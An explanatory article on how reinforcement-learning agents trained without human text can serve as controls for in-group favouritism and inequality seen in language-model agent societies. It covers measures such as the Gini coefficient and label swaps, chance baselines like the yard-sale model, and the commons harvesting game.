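# Agents trained without human text as controls for inequality and in-group favouritism

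## What a control trained without human text can show

A from-scratch control is a population of learning agents that an experimenter compares with a population of language-model agents. Language-model agents choose actions using a model pretrained on a vast body of human writing. From-scratch agents, sometimes called tabula-rasa agents, start with random network weights and learn only from reward in their environment, without human text or demonstrations. If both populations come to favour their own group, or let resources accumulate with a few agents, then that behaviour does not require human text.

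Experiments on simulated societies show why such a control is needed. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, found that a shared history led 13 of 15 OpenAI models to favour their own group. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that the mean Gini coefficient of songs' market shares rose from 0.446 among independent agents to 0.794 under strong social influence. The coefficient is 0 when all songs are equally popular and close to 1 when one song has the whole market. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, describe "tribes" among agents that compete for a limited resource. People also do all of these things, and the models learned from text that people wrote.

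Inequality or in-group favouritism among agents may be inherited content, meaning beliefs, norms or habits that a model takes from text or behaviour produced by people. It may also come from the incentives of the task, if the task rewards any competent learner for hoarding or excluding others. Or it may come from general features of learning, such as the tendency of a trial-and-error learner to repeat whatever was rewarded early.

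*Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to show that learning alone can split a population into two camps. The agents hold yes-or-no opinions on a list of issues, and each keeps a running estimate of how far to distrust every other agent. Agreement builds trust, and an agent that distrusts a speaker moves its opinion away from what the speaker states. The camps form from random starting conditions, although no agent has a group bias, and they are unrelated to the arbitrary labels, A and B, that the researchers gave the agents. Discrimination by label appears when the researchers build a label bias into some agents' updates. Agents in the simulation follow a Bayesian rule and receive no reward, so they illustrate what learning alone can produce but are not a from-scratch control in the strict sense.

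Separating the explanations inside a language model is hard, as a 2025 dispute over a much simpler behaviour showed. In one experiment, language-model agents earned points for picking the same symbol as a partner and lost points for a mismatch, and whole populations settled on a single convention. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models might be reproducing published research on such games. When they described the game to 14 models, ten times each, most identified it as a coordination game and gave the best move after a success, and many also predicted how the game would end.

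Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defend their experiment in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They argue that recognising the game does not tell an agent which of several equivalent symbols will win, and that small committed minorities had overturned settled conventions. This answer works for conventions because the literature does not determine which symbol wins, but it is much weaker for studies of favouritism and inequality, where a model could copy the published finding. Flint Ashery and colleagues grant that data leakage may be a problem in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of money and the other can refuse it. In their informal trials, most models cited the existing literature as the basis for their choices. Barrie and Törnberg regard the problem as intractable without strict control over the training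 data. From-scratch agents provide the most drastic form of that control, since they have no training text.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The agent's network stores its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard definition of the agent's goal, which is to choose the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Most experiments also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, so that a reward now counts for more than the same reward later.

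Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used a method in which the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each step the agent corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the next situation. The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The term in brackets is the error, the difference between what the step turned out to be worth and what the agent had estimated.

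In a simple example, an agent walks down a corridor with an apple at the end. Only eating the apple gives a reward, which is 1. The agent starts on a "far" square, two steps from the apple, and passes a "near" square on the way. α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, all estimates start at 0, and the agent happens to walk straight ahead. In the first run, the step into the apple raises the estimate for moving forward from the near square to 0.5. In the second run, the step from far to near still gives no reward, but it leads to a square where moving forward now has an estimate of 0.5, so the estimate for moving forward from the far square rises to 0.225. The step into the apple then raises the near estimate to 0.75. After a third run, the far and near estimates are 0.45 and 0.875, and with more runs they approach 0.9 and 1. On both squares, moving forward now has a higher estimate than standing still, which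 is still at 0, so the agent walks to the apple without having been told what an apple is.

Real experiments replace the list of estimates with a neural network, because a screen of coloured pixels can take too many forms for a list. The network's weights start random, so the first policy is arbitrary. Leibo and colleagues had their agents act entirely at random at first and gradually lowered the share of random actions to one in ten, which kept the agents trying alternatives. A training run's random starting point is called its seed, and runs from independent seeds are independent repetitions of the experiment. People still choose the reward, the senses and the learning rule, so "from scratch" means without human text, not without any human influence.

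### Several learners in one world

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in one environment, each adjusting to reward while the others also change. The usual mathematical description is the partially observed Markov game. It has a set of states S, each a complete arrangement of the map, the apples and the players. An observation function O(s, i) fixes what player i sees of state s. Each player has a set of actions, and once all of them have acted, a transition function T gives the probabilities of the next state. Each player also has a reward function r_i. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the present actions. Player i's long-term payoff is

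V_i = E [ Σ γ^t r_i(s_t, a_t) ]

which is the expected discounted sum of its own rewards. The term a_t stands for the actions of all players together, so what one agent earns depends on what the others do. Exclusion and favouritism become possible at this point.

The simplest agents for such a game are independent learners. Each one updates only from its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of the environment, so when a rival learns to fight, the learner responds as it would to any other change in its surroundings. Its learning rule contains no term for loyalty, fairness or group membership.

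A social dilemma sets individual gain against collective gain. For two players who can cooperate or defect, let R be the payoff of mutual cooperation, P that of mutual defection, T that of defecting against a cooperator and S that of cooperating with a defector. Leibo and colleagues adopt a definition that requires R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, together with either T > R (greed) or P > S (fear). The Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, P = 1, T = 4 and S = 0 meets every condition. In a sequential social dilemma the same inequalities hold, but cooperation and defection are policies carried out over many steps. In the apple-gathering game of the 2017 experiments, a player could fire a beam that removed a rival for a while. Firing gave no direct reward and only left more apples for the shooter, yet agents learned to fire often where apples grew back slowly. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tests eight language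 models as agents in sequential social dilemmas, so agents trained with and without human text can face the same kind of task.

Melting Pot is a suite of multi-agent test environments from the AI company DeepMind. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) defines a test scenario as a substrate plus a background population. The substrate is the physical world and its rules, which the agents must discover by exploring. After the agents train there, evaluators place them among a background population of strangers and measure how well they fare. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes the second version, which has over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios. Its main score is the average reward of the agents under test, and evaluators can also measure how unequally rewards are distributed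 among the strangers.

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated economy from the software company Salesforce. Four agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins, while another learner, the planner, sets income taxes. The agents and the planner start with no knowledge of the world or of economic theory. The agents differ in skill, so the same house earns one 11.3 coins and another 22.2. Zheng and colleagues identify these differences, together with unequal starting places, as the main driver of inequality in the simulation. If language-model agents in this economy showed similar inequality, an experimenter would have little reason to attribute it to human text.

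### Reading the comparison

Suppose an experimenter runs both populations on the same task and decides, for each, whether the pattern exceeds what chance would produce. The table shows which conclusions each combination of results supports.

| | Language-model population shows the pattern | Language-model population does not show it |
|---|---|---|
| Control shows the pattern | Human text is not necessary for the pattern in this task. The language model may still have taken it from text. | Task and learning can produce the pattern. Something about the language model or its setting prevents it. |
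| Control does not show it | Inherited content becomes a stronger candidate, provided that the control could have learned the pattern and the two set-ups match. | The comparison favours no source. The task may be unable to bring out the pattern in any agent. |

Agents trained without human text and language models both divide into lasting roles when they compete for a limited resource. In the El Farol Bar problem, each agent decides every round whether to request a unit of a resource with fixed capacity, and asking is a mistake when too many others ask. Earlier research reviewed by Mori and Johnson predicts that reinforcement learners in this game split into agents that persistently ask and agents that persistently abstain, so the division doesn't require human text. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), which concerns a different pattern, treats a match between text-free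 agents and language models as evidence that the demands of the task produce the structure. Such a match is some evidence, but it is weaker when the game is famous. The El Farol problem has a large literature, and a language model could reproduce the roles from it even though a reinforcement learner finds them unaided.

A pattern that appears only in the language models does not by itself show that human text caused it, because the agents trained from scratch may have been too weak to learn it. In *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*, Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022) report that independent learners failed to discover beneficial alliances in simple models of economic competition, but learned to form and enforce them when given a mechanism for making contracts. An experimenter should therefore check that the same learner acquires the pattern when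 the task rewards it directly. The set-ups must also match, and a prompt can make them differ because it is human text too. Mori and Johnson, for example, gave some of their agents cautious or contrarian personalities in words, which an agent trained from scratch cannot receive.

Language models can also be more cooperative or even-handed than controls trained without human text. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether human-biased priors reduce the failures of simple reinforcement learners in social dilemmas. One model, GPT-OSS-120B at low thinking effort, cooperated so readily that greedy agents could exploit it. A few of the newest models in Chen's experiments likewise divided points almost evenly between groups. Human text, or the further training that developers add to it, may have supplied norms of sharing. The difference in time may also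 explain the gap, since Chen's agents had ten rounds together before the test, while Agapiou and colleagues trained each of theirs for a billion steps.

When neither population shows the pattern, the experimenter learns little about where it comes from. For instance, agents may have no reason to hoard when resources are plentiful, and the same task with scarcer resources could produce any of the other three results.

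### "Not necessary" and "not the cause"

If agents trained without human text show a pattern such as in-group favouritism, then human text is not necessary to produce it. The language model may still have acquired the pattern from human text. Similarly, a child can learn that a stove is hot by touching it, but a particular child may have learned it from a parent's warning.

A simple calculation illustrates how much a control's result can change the conclusion. Suppose there is a probability of 1/2 that the task and learning are enough to produce the pattern and, independently, a probability of 1/2 that inherited content is enough. Assume also that the task works the same way on both populations and that the language models show the pattern whenever at least one source is enough. Once the language models show the pattern, the probability that inherited content is enough rises to 2/3. If the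 control also shows the pattern, that probability returns to 1/2. If a perfect control does not show it, the probability rises to 1. But if the control's learner would find the pattern only half the time when the task and learning are enough, its failure to find the pattern raises the probability only to 3/4.

Finding the cause inside a language model requires intervening on the model. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) takes this approach because a pattern alone does not show which candidate rule produced it. Chen changed the history that agents saw during the game, and favouritism reversed when that history showed their own group favouring the other side. This identifies a cause within the experiment but does not explain why the models conform to what they see. They may have learned to conform from human writing. A direct test would change only the pretraining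 text, whereas a from-scratch control removes the text and also changes the kind of agent.

### The same problem with human subjects

In minimal-group experiments, researchers divide volunteers by something trivial, such as whether they prefer the painter Klee or the painter Kandinsky. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* recounts that even this division can lead to immediate discrimination between the groups. Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, list four common explanations for in-group favouritism: evolved mental modules, socially learned identities, structures of power and the by-products of general-purpose learning. The last needs no motive, since people tend to like what is familiar and usually meet members of their own group more often.

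Experiments with newly invented groups remove any history between the groups, but they cannot distinguish between these accounts because every volunteer still has an evolved brain and years of social experience. An instinct for coalitions might explain both the laboratory result and the group conflicts of ordinary life. Alternatively, people might learn in ordinary life that groups matter and then apply that lesson to the invented groups. Experiments with pretrained language models have a similar limitation, because the experimenter did not control what the model learned beforehand.

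Köster and colleagues therefore replaced the volunteers with agents trained from scratch, which they describe as a "null-model" for social interaction. The networks began with random weights and the agents' colours had no effect on payoffs, so the agents must have learned to prefer their own colour from experience in the simulation. The researchers conclude that innate motives are not necessary for in-group favouritism, but add that such motives probably also contribute to it in people.

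## Choosing measures and finding what chance alone produces

Before comparing a from-scratch control with a population of language-model agents, an experimenter has to choose a measure for each pattern and work out what value chance alone would produce. When agents make fair bets with one another, one of them can end up owning everything even though none of them learns anything. Agents of one colour can crowd into a corner of the map just because they started there.

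### The Gini coefficient and its ceiling

The Gini coefficient compares every agent with every other. For N agents with amounts x_1 to x_N, the formula is

G = Σ_i Σ_j |x_i − x_j| / (2N Σ_i x_i)

Suppose four agents collect 10, 6, 3 and 1 apples. The six pairs differ by 4, 7, 9, 3, 5 and 2 apples, which sum to 30. The double sum counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 60. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 20 = 160, so G = 60/160 = 0.375.

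In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) studied a commons game in which twelve agents harvest a shared stock of apples that can run out. They report an equality score, E = 1 − G. The four agents in the example have E = 0.625.

If one of the four agents takes all 20 apples, three pairs differ by 20 and the other three by 0. The numerator is then 120 and G is 0.75, the highest value possible with four agents. The maximum for N agents is (N − 1)/N, which is about 0.92 for twelve agents and 0.999 for a thousand. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (Wagner, 2025) gives the maximum as 1, which is close enough for a national economy but far too high for a game with four players.

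The ceiling on G affects comparisons between studies. With the formula that Perolat and colleagues use, E cannot fall below 0.25 for four agents or 0.08 for twelve, even if one agent collects everything. Zheng and colleagues, whose simulated economy has four agents, remove the ceiling by defining equality as 1 − G × N/(N − 1), which runs from 0 to 1 for any number of agents. Both studies call their measure "equality", but the agents with 10, 6, 3 and 1 apples score 0.625 on the first and 0.5 on the second.

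Rescaling does not make groups of different sizes fully comparable either. If half the agents share everything equally and the other half have nothing, the plain Gini is 0.5 for both four and twelve agents, but the rescaled Gini is 0.67 for four and 0.55 for twelve. It is safest to give the control and the language-model population the same number of agents, and to report that number with the formula. The Gini also assumes that no amount is negative. In a game with fines, some agents' rewards can be negative and the total can be close to zero, in which case G can exceed 1.

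### Inequality that lasts

An episode is one play of the game, from one reset to the next. A high Gini within an episode does not show whether the same agent will win the next one. If four agents take turns winning everything, the Gini is 0.75 in every episode, but their totals over four episodes are equal, so the Gini of those totals is 0. If one agent wins everything in all four episodes, both figures are 0.75. An experimenter should therefore report both the average Gini of single episodes and the Gini of totals over many episodes.

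A rank-persistence measure shows more directly whether agents keep their places. The experimenter divides the episodes into an early and a late block, ranks the agents by total reward in each, and computes Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (N(N² − 1))

Here d is the change in one agent's rank. The coefficient ρ is 1 if the order stays the same, −1 if it reverses, and 0 on average if the two orders are unrelated. If the top two of four agents swap places, Σ d² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

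Small groups often score high by luck. Four agents can finish in only 24 orders, so unrelated blocks match perfectly in one run out of 24 on average. The standard deviation of ρ under chance is 1/√(N − 1), or 0.58 for four agents and 0.30 for twelve. Averaging over 20 independent seeds reduces the four-agent figure to 0.13, which is small enough to detect a moderate tendency.

Perolat and colleagues used a simpler check. In each run, they picked the agent that did best in the first 1,000 episodes and followed its reward through the rest of training. Whether its lead lasted depended on the map. Only the later episodes count as evidence, because an agent picked for its early success was probably also lucky early on.

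An agent can keep a high rank without having learned anything. If it starts every episode next to the richest patch, it will stay on top even if it moves at random, so the experimenter should shuffle starting places between episodes. The possible causes of a lasting lead also depend on whether the agents share a network. In the economy of Zheng and colleagues, all agents share one set of weights, so a useful trick that one agent discovers becomes available to the rest, and a lasting lead would have to come from skill or position. Perolat and colleagues gave each agent its own network, so an agent could get ahead by learning first. Language-model agents that all run on one model resemble the shared case in this respect.

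### Income and wealth

Income is what an agent receives during a period, and wealth is what it has accumulated. The equality score of Perolat and colleagues measures income, because agents don't carry apples over into the next episode. Zheng and colleagues measure wealth, because their agents keep their coins through ten tax periods and the score uses the final holdings.

Income and wealth can have very different Ginis for the same agents. Suppose that a random one of four agents receives a coin in each period. The Gini of income is 0.75 in every period. After 100 periods each agent has around 25 coins, and the Gini of wealth is only about 0.08, because good and bad luck have largely cancelled out. Wealth behaves differently if it helps an agent earn more. Wagner makes this distinction for people. Those with less wealth accumulate it mostly through wages, which add up, while those with more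 accumulate it mostly through assets, which multiply.

Comparisons with real countries often mix income and wealth. As *Limiting risk to reduce inequality* (2025) points out, published Gini figures more commonly describe income, while simulations of exchange produce distributions of wealth.

### Favouritism as a response to a label

In-group favouritism needs a definition that an experimenter can apply without guessing at motives. The label-swap definition is

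F = P(good treatment | partner has own label) − P(good treatment | partner has other label)

where the partner is the same in every respect except the label. "Good treatment" can be any action that the task makes measurable, such as sharing, holding fire, or choosing this partner over another one.

To measure F, the experimenter freezes a copy of the trained agent, pairs it with a partner that follows a script, and records what the agent does. The experimenter then repeats the trial with the same payoffs, changing only the partner's colour. The partner is scripted because a live one might behave worse if the agent treated it badly, and the agent would then be reacting to behaviour as well as colour. The same swap works for a language model, where the label is a word in the prompt.

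The experimenter has to test agents of both colours. Suppose red agents treat red partners well 70% of the time and blue partners 30% of the time, which gives F = 0.4. If blue agents do the same, their F is −0.4 and the average is 0. Both groups prefer red partners, perhaps because red stands out against the background, and neither favours partners for sharing its colour.

Clustering can look like favouritism on a map. Red agents that start near the northern orchard will have mostly red neighbours even if no agent can see colour. Clusters can also form because agents respond to labels. *Agent-Based Models in Social Physics* (Quang, Jung and colleagues, 2018) describes Thomas Schelling's 1971 segregation model, in which agents move away when too few of their neighbours are like them, and the groups separate. Swapping labels changes the behaviour of Schelling's agents but not that of agents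 that cannot see colour.

An agent may also avoid strangers. If it has mostly met partners of its own colour, a preference for familiar partners will look like a preference for that colour. Testing the agent with two partners it has never met, one of each colour, is better than recolouring a familiar partner, which may then look like a stranger. A further trial, with a familiar partner of the other colour and an unfamiliar one of the agent's own colour, shows which cue has more influence.

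Sorting by skill can also look like favouritism. In a group of four red and four blue agents with randomly assigned skills, the two most skilled agents have the same colour in three cases out of seven. Any agent that seeks out skilled partners will then seem to prefer that colour. The script avoids this by giving both partners the same skill.

The label swap doesn't show why a label matters. If blue partners often cheated during training, an agent may treat a blue partner badly even when that partner is scripted to cooperate. F includes both this statistical discrimination and preferences with no basis in experience. To tell the two apart, the experimenter needs to know or control how partners of each colour behaved during training.

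The chance level for F is 0, but a single agent will rarely score exactly 0. Even an untrained network, with random weights, usually responds a little differently to red and blue. The experimenter should run the same trials on untrained copies and average over both colours and many seeds. A hundred trials on one frozen agent give a precise score for that agent, but only one observation of what learning produces.

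Chance levels for mixing are less obvious. In the group of four red and four blue agents, each agent shares its colour with three of its seven possible partners, so random pairing produces same-colour pairs 43% of the time, not 50%. To find the chance level for clustering on a map, the experimenter can shuffle the colours among the recorded positions many times and compute the clustering for each shuffle. If the two colours started in different places, shuffling will set the chance level too low, and a better baseline is a population of agents that start in those same places and move randomly.

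### What random exchange produces

The level of inequality that chance alone produces depends on how resources change hands. *An H theorem for Boltzmann's equation for the Yard-Sale Model* (2014) traces the idea of explaining wealth by simple exchange rules back to Angle's 1986 work.

Under one such rule, two randomly chosen agents pool everything they own and split it at random. Chakraborti explains in *Distributions of money in model markets of economy* that wealth then settles into an exponential distribution wherever it started, and most agents end up with little. The Gini of that distribution is 0.5. In *Economics Simulation*, a programming notebook, 5,000 actors start with 100 units each and reach a Gini of 0.49 after 20,000 trades, and it stays close to 0.5 from then on.

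For a small group of N agents, the average is lower, at (N − 1)/(2N). With four agents it is 0.375, which is also the Gini of the agents with 10, 6, 3 and 1 apples. So a group in which one agent has ten times as much as another may be no more unequal than random splitting would make it on average.

In the yard-sale model, two agents meet and bet a fraction of the poorer one's wealth on a fair coin toss. Chakraborti proposed the model, and Hayes named it in a popular article in 2002. In an earlier model, the stake was a share of the loser's wealth, so nobody would willingly trade with a poorer agent. Under the yard-sale rule, rich and poor agents have no strategic reason to avoid each other.

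Suppose two agents have 100 coins each and always bet a fifth of what the poorer one holds. The first bet is for 20 coins and leaves them with 120 and 80, so the next is for 16. If the first loser wins this time, it has 96 coins, 4 fewer than it started with, and the other agent has 104. If it loses again, it has 64 coins and the next stake falls to 12.8. Every bet is fair, and an agent has 100 coins on average over the four possible results of two coin flips (136, 104, 96 or 64). But the poorer agent's losses shrink its later stakes, which makes it hard to catch up.

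*A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model* (Börgers and Greengard, 2023) gives a short proof that one agent ends up with everything. Let total wealth be 1, and define concentration as the sum of the squares of all agents' shares. It is 1/N when all N agents have equal shares and 1 when one agent has everything. After agents with shares x and y bet an amount w, the squares of their shares add up to either (x − w)² + (y + w)² or (x + w)² + (y − w)². The average of the two is x² + y² + 2w², so every bet raises expected concentration by 2w². In the example, the first bet raises it from 0.50 to 0.52.

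Concentration can't exceed 1, so the stakes must shrink towards zero. Each stake is a fraction of the poorer agent's wealth, so the poorer agent in every pair must eventually have almost nothing. This is possible only if every agent but one has almost nothing. An agent's chance of ending up with nearly all the wealth equals its starting share, so each of four agents that start equal has a 1/4 chance.

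The table compares the yard-sale model with four rules from *Economics Simulation*, which the notebook ran for 200,000 trades. No agent learns under any of these rules.

| Exchange rule | Gini after many trades | Does the richest agent stay richest? |
|---|---|---|
| Each keeps half; a random split of the rest usually changes little | about 0.23 | No |
| 31% of the pot goes equally to both; they split the rest at random | 0.33 | No |
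| Both split the whole pot at random | 0.50 | No |
| The winner takes the whole pot | 0.99 | No |
| Yard sale: the stake is a fraction of the poorer agent's wealth | approaches (N − 1)/N | Yes |

The last two rows show that chance alone can produce extreme inequality with or without a lasting winner, so an experimenter needs a measure of persistence as well as a Gini coefficient. When the winner takes the whole pot, one agent eventually has everything, but it loses it all the next time it loses a coin toss. In the yard-sale model, the owner keeps everything because a penniless agent has nothing to stake.

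The outcome also depends on how long the agents trade. In Chakraborti's simulation of 1,000 agents, the money was still spread over a wide range of holdings after 10,000 trades. After 15 million trades, or about 30,000 per agent, more than 99% of the agents had no money. A chance simulation should therefore run for as many exchanges as the experiment it is meant to match.

*Equal opportunities lead to maximum wealth inequality* (2022) extends the result to any market in which every agent has the same expected rate of return. Börgers and Greengard show that wealth also concentrates when the coin is biased towards the richer party. Under a fair coin, an agent that stakes less is exactly as likely to end up with everything as one that stakes more. *Limiting risk to reduce inequality* examines a version with a factor that protects poorer agents, where capping the stake does lower the Gini coefficient.

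Any tax on wealth, however small, prevents total concentration if the agents share the proceeds equally. If the tax takes a fraction χ of all wealth at each step, each of the N agents always has at least χ/N of the total. Who trades with whom also matters. *Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution on Erdős-Rényi random networks* (2025) cites Börgers and Greengard's finding that when agents trade only with their neighbours on a network, wealth collects with several agents instead of one, and no two of them are neighbours.

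The chance model in a control experiment must therefore copy the task's exchange rule, its taxes and which agents interact. In a trading game where what the poorer party owns limits the stakes, a Gini near the ceiling and an unchanging winner would not be evidence of hoarding, because chance alone can produce both. The yard-sale model is the wrong baseline for a game where agents only pick apples and cannot lose them, and the random-coin example is closer.

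### Unequal wealth under fixed rules

Sugarscape, which Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell proposed in 1996, adds a landscape where agents gather sugar by fixed rules and learn nothing. Runestone Academy's *Sugarscape* describes a version with 400 agents on a grid with two sugar-rich regions. Each agent starts with 5 to 25 units of sugar, sees 1 to 6 cells in each direction, and burns 1 to 4 units per step, all set at random. On its turn, an agent moves to the free cell in view with the most sugar, takes all of it and burns what it needs. An agent that runs out dies. The sugar then grows back, typically by one unit per cell.

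The population falls to about 250, and the survivors tend to be agents that see far or consume little. Runestone Academy's *Wealth Inequality* gives agents a lifespan of 60 to 100 steps and replaces each one that dies, in order to obtain a stable distribution. After 500 steps, a quarter of the agents have about 10 units or less, the median is about 20, and the richest has more than 150. In a similar version, Modeling Commons' *Sugarscape 3 Wealth Distribution*, only a minority of agents have more than the average.

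Much of this inequality comes from differences that the designers built in. Quang and colleagues argue that it arises from the agents' interactions, because it persists when modellers change the agents' metabolism or starting sugar. That is weak evidence for their claim, since the agents still differ in eyesight and the sugar still lies in two heaps.

Stevenson (2021), in *Dynamics of Wealth Inequality in Simple Artificial Societies*, ran a stricter test with identical agents on a flat landscape, where every cell holds the same amount. Large inequality still appeared, with Gini coefficients of 0.688 and 0.73 in two scenarios where natural selection had set the birth parameters. Some of this inequality probably comes from age differences, since newborn agents start with nothing. Inequality was highest during and after the population's early growth, when a few founders had a rich, empty landscape.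 In one scenario with slow reproduction, the founders' stores took more than 35,000 cycles to run down.

Timing can therefore create a large and long-lasting gap even when abilities and surroundings are equal. From-scratch agents usually start together, but the first to learn a profitable strategy could gain a similar head start.

### The ladder of comparison agents

A chance model worked out on paper omits the details of a particular environment. An experimenter can include them by running a series of increasingly capable agents through the same task and taking the same measurements of each.

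The first baseline is a group of agents with a random policy, which shows how much inequality or clustering follows from the map, the starting places and the length of an episode. Agents in training can perform worse than this baseline. In the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, agents at the worst point of training collected less than half as many apples as they had at the start, when they acted at random.

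Agents that follow a fixed rule, such as walking to the nearest apple, are competent but do not learn. Inequality among them can still vary widely with the rules of the task. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) simulated agents that copy one another's strategies by a set formula. The Gini was about 0.65 when shared pools paid out in proportion to contributions, and about 0.3 when a trained planner decided the payouts. If a fixed rule ignores labels, F is exactly 0, and any separation by colour must be a by-product of something else.

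A simple tabular learner, like the agent in the corridor, updates each entry in its list of estimates separately. If the list has one entry per partner, a bad experience with one blue agent doesn't affect how the learner treats the next. If it has one entry per colour, the experience carries over, but only because the experimenter supplied the category. Running both versions shows whether grouping partners by colour improves the learner's performance in the task.

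A deep learner uses a neural network instead of a table and extends what it learns to situations that look similar. It can come to treat unfamiliar agents of the same colour alike, even if no one has told it that colour defines a group. The deep learner is the actual from-scratch control, and the simpler agents help explain its results. If random agents produce a Gini coefficient of 0.35 and deep learners produce one of 0.38, learning has added little inequality. A large increase from random to fixed-rule agents suggests that competent harvesting is the cause. If a pattern appears only in deep learners, it may depend on generalisation or on strategies too complicated for a table to represent.

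These comparisons need many random seeds. Stevenson ran each scenario 100 times and reported a Gini of 0.73 for one, with a spread of 14%, or about 0.10 in either direction. The other scenario's Gini was 0.688, and the gap of about 0.04 is too small to predict which of two single runs would be more unequal. The experimenter should also choose the measures before seeing the results. With ten independent measures and a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

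## Testing for inequality in a shared-resource game

When agents gather from a common stock, inequality can arise through exclusion, where some agents keep others away from a resource. Many experiments on this build on the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, in which twelve agents move around a grid for 1,000 steps per episode. Each agent trains its own network by Q-learning on its own rewards. It sees itself in blue and all the others in red, so it cannot tell its rivals apart by colour.

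Besides moving, turning and standing still, an agent can fire a beam. Any agent in the beam's path disappears from the game for 25 steps. Firing neither adds nor subtracts points, but the shooter loses a little time aiming, and the target misses the apples it could have picked in that time.

The chance that an apple grows back depends on how many apples remain within two squares of the empty spot.

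| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never regrows in that episode |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

Suppose an agent finds the last apple in a patch, and leaving it would yield six apples in the long run. If the agent is alone on the map, it should wait, because it will collect all six. But if it is one of twelve equally quick harvesters, it can expect only half an apple from waiting, so it does better to eat the apple now.

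Perolat and colleagues first trained a single agent on a small map, where an agent acting at random sometimes ate every apple. The trained agent came close to the best possible policy and kept the apples from running out. The learner can therefore limit its harvest when it alone loses by overharvesting, so weak learning does not by itself explain a collapse among twelve agents.

### Plenty, collapse and recovery

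On a large map without walled regions, the twelve agents went through three phases. Perolat and colleagues tracked these phases using the total harvest, the equality score and two other measures. "Sustainability" is the average time within an episode at which agents collect their rewards, so it falls when they eat everything early. "Peace" is the average number of agents in play, excluding those temporarily out after being hit.

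In the first phase, "naïvety", which lasted about 900 episodes, the agents wandered at random and ate any apples they found. Apples stayed plentiful. The agents learned to head for dense patches, and they soon stopped firing because it brought them no reward.

In the "tragedy" phase, the agents had become so good at harvesting that the apples had no time to grow back. At the height of this phase, no apples were left on the map about halfway through each episode.

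The "maturity" phase began around episode 1,500. When apples were scarce, agents discovered that removing a rival left more for themselves. They then learned to fire when apples were more and more plentiful. Peace declined steadily, but the total harvest recovered and ended slightly above its starting level.

Conflict restored the stock by reducing the number of agents harvesting at any one time. If each agent spends 75 steps in play between hits and then 25 steps out, only nine of the twelve are harvesting on average. Fewer apples are eaten, so more remain next to each gap. Going from four neighbouring apples to five doubles the chance of regrowth, so the stock can recover even if no agent tries to conserve it.

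When the researchers disabled the beam, agents frequently exhausted the apples before an episode ended. This supports their explanation, but the beam also lets an agent guard a patch and harvest it slowly. An experimenter could separate the two effects by disabling the beam and removing random agents at the rate the beam had removed them. If the stock recovered just as well, having fewer harvesters would be enough to explain the recovery.

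The agents fought more than was good for the group. Perolat and colleagues mixed agents that fired with agents that didn't and compared their harvests. Late in training, an agent harvested more by firing, whatever the others did, which pushes all twelve agents towards firing. But the average harvest was highest when only five of the twelve fired.

### Walls, entrances and the first agent to learn

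To test whether exclusion causes inequality, Perolat and colleagues gave all twelve agents the beam and varied the map. On the basic map, walls enclose separate regions of apples, each with a single entrance. Another map adds two entrances to each region, and another has no interior walls. All three maps have apples in the same places, so they differ only in how hard a region is to guard. A fourth map keeps the single entrances but packs the apples in one region closer together, so they grow back faster.

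The researchers compared the equality scores of many runs and found more inequality where exclusion was easier. They also checked whether the agent that did best in the first 1,000 episodes kept its lead.

| Map | Inequality | Early leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| One entrance per region, equal regions | Higher | Temporary |
| One entrance per region, one richer region | Higher | Lasting |
| Three entrances per region, equal regions | Lower | None |
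| No interior walls | Lower | None |

On both maps with single entrances, the first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the rewards for a long time. Its lead eventually disappeared when the regions were equal, but the other agents never caught up when one region was richer.

A likely reason is that when the regions are alike, an agent that learns late can still claim one as good as the others, but only one agent can own the richest region. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because the richer region appeared only on a map with single entrances. A rich region might produce a lasting leader even without walls, because one agent learned to reach it first. Testing this would require a map with a rich region and no walls.

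The evidence that walls affect equality is stronger than the evidence on early leaders because it comes from repeated runs. The evidence on early leaders appears to come from one population on each map, so the experiments showing temporary and lasting leads need repeating with many independent seeds.

Even so, the results partly answer the question about human text. These agents had read nothing about property or territory, and they could not recognise one another by colour. They still learned to take unequal shares when walls made exclusion easy, although the designers had supplied the beam and the walls.

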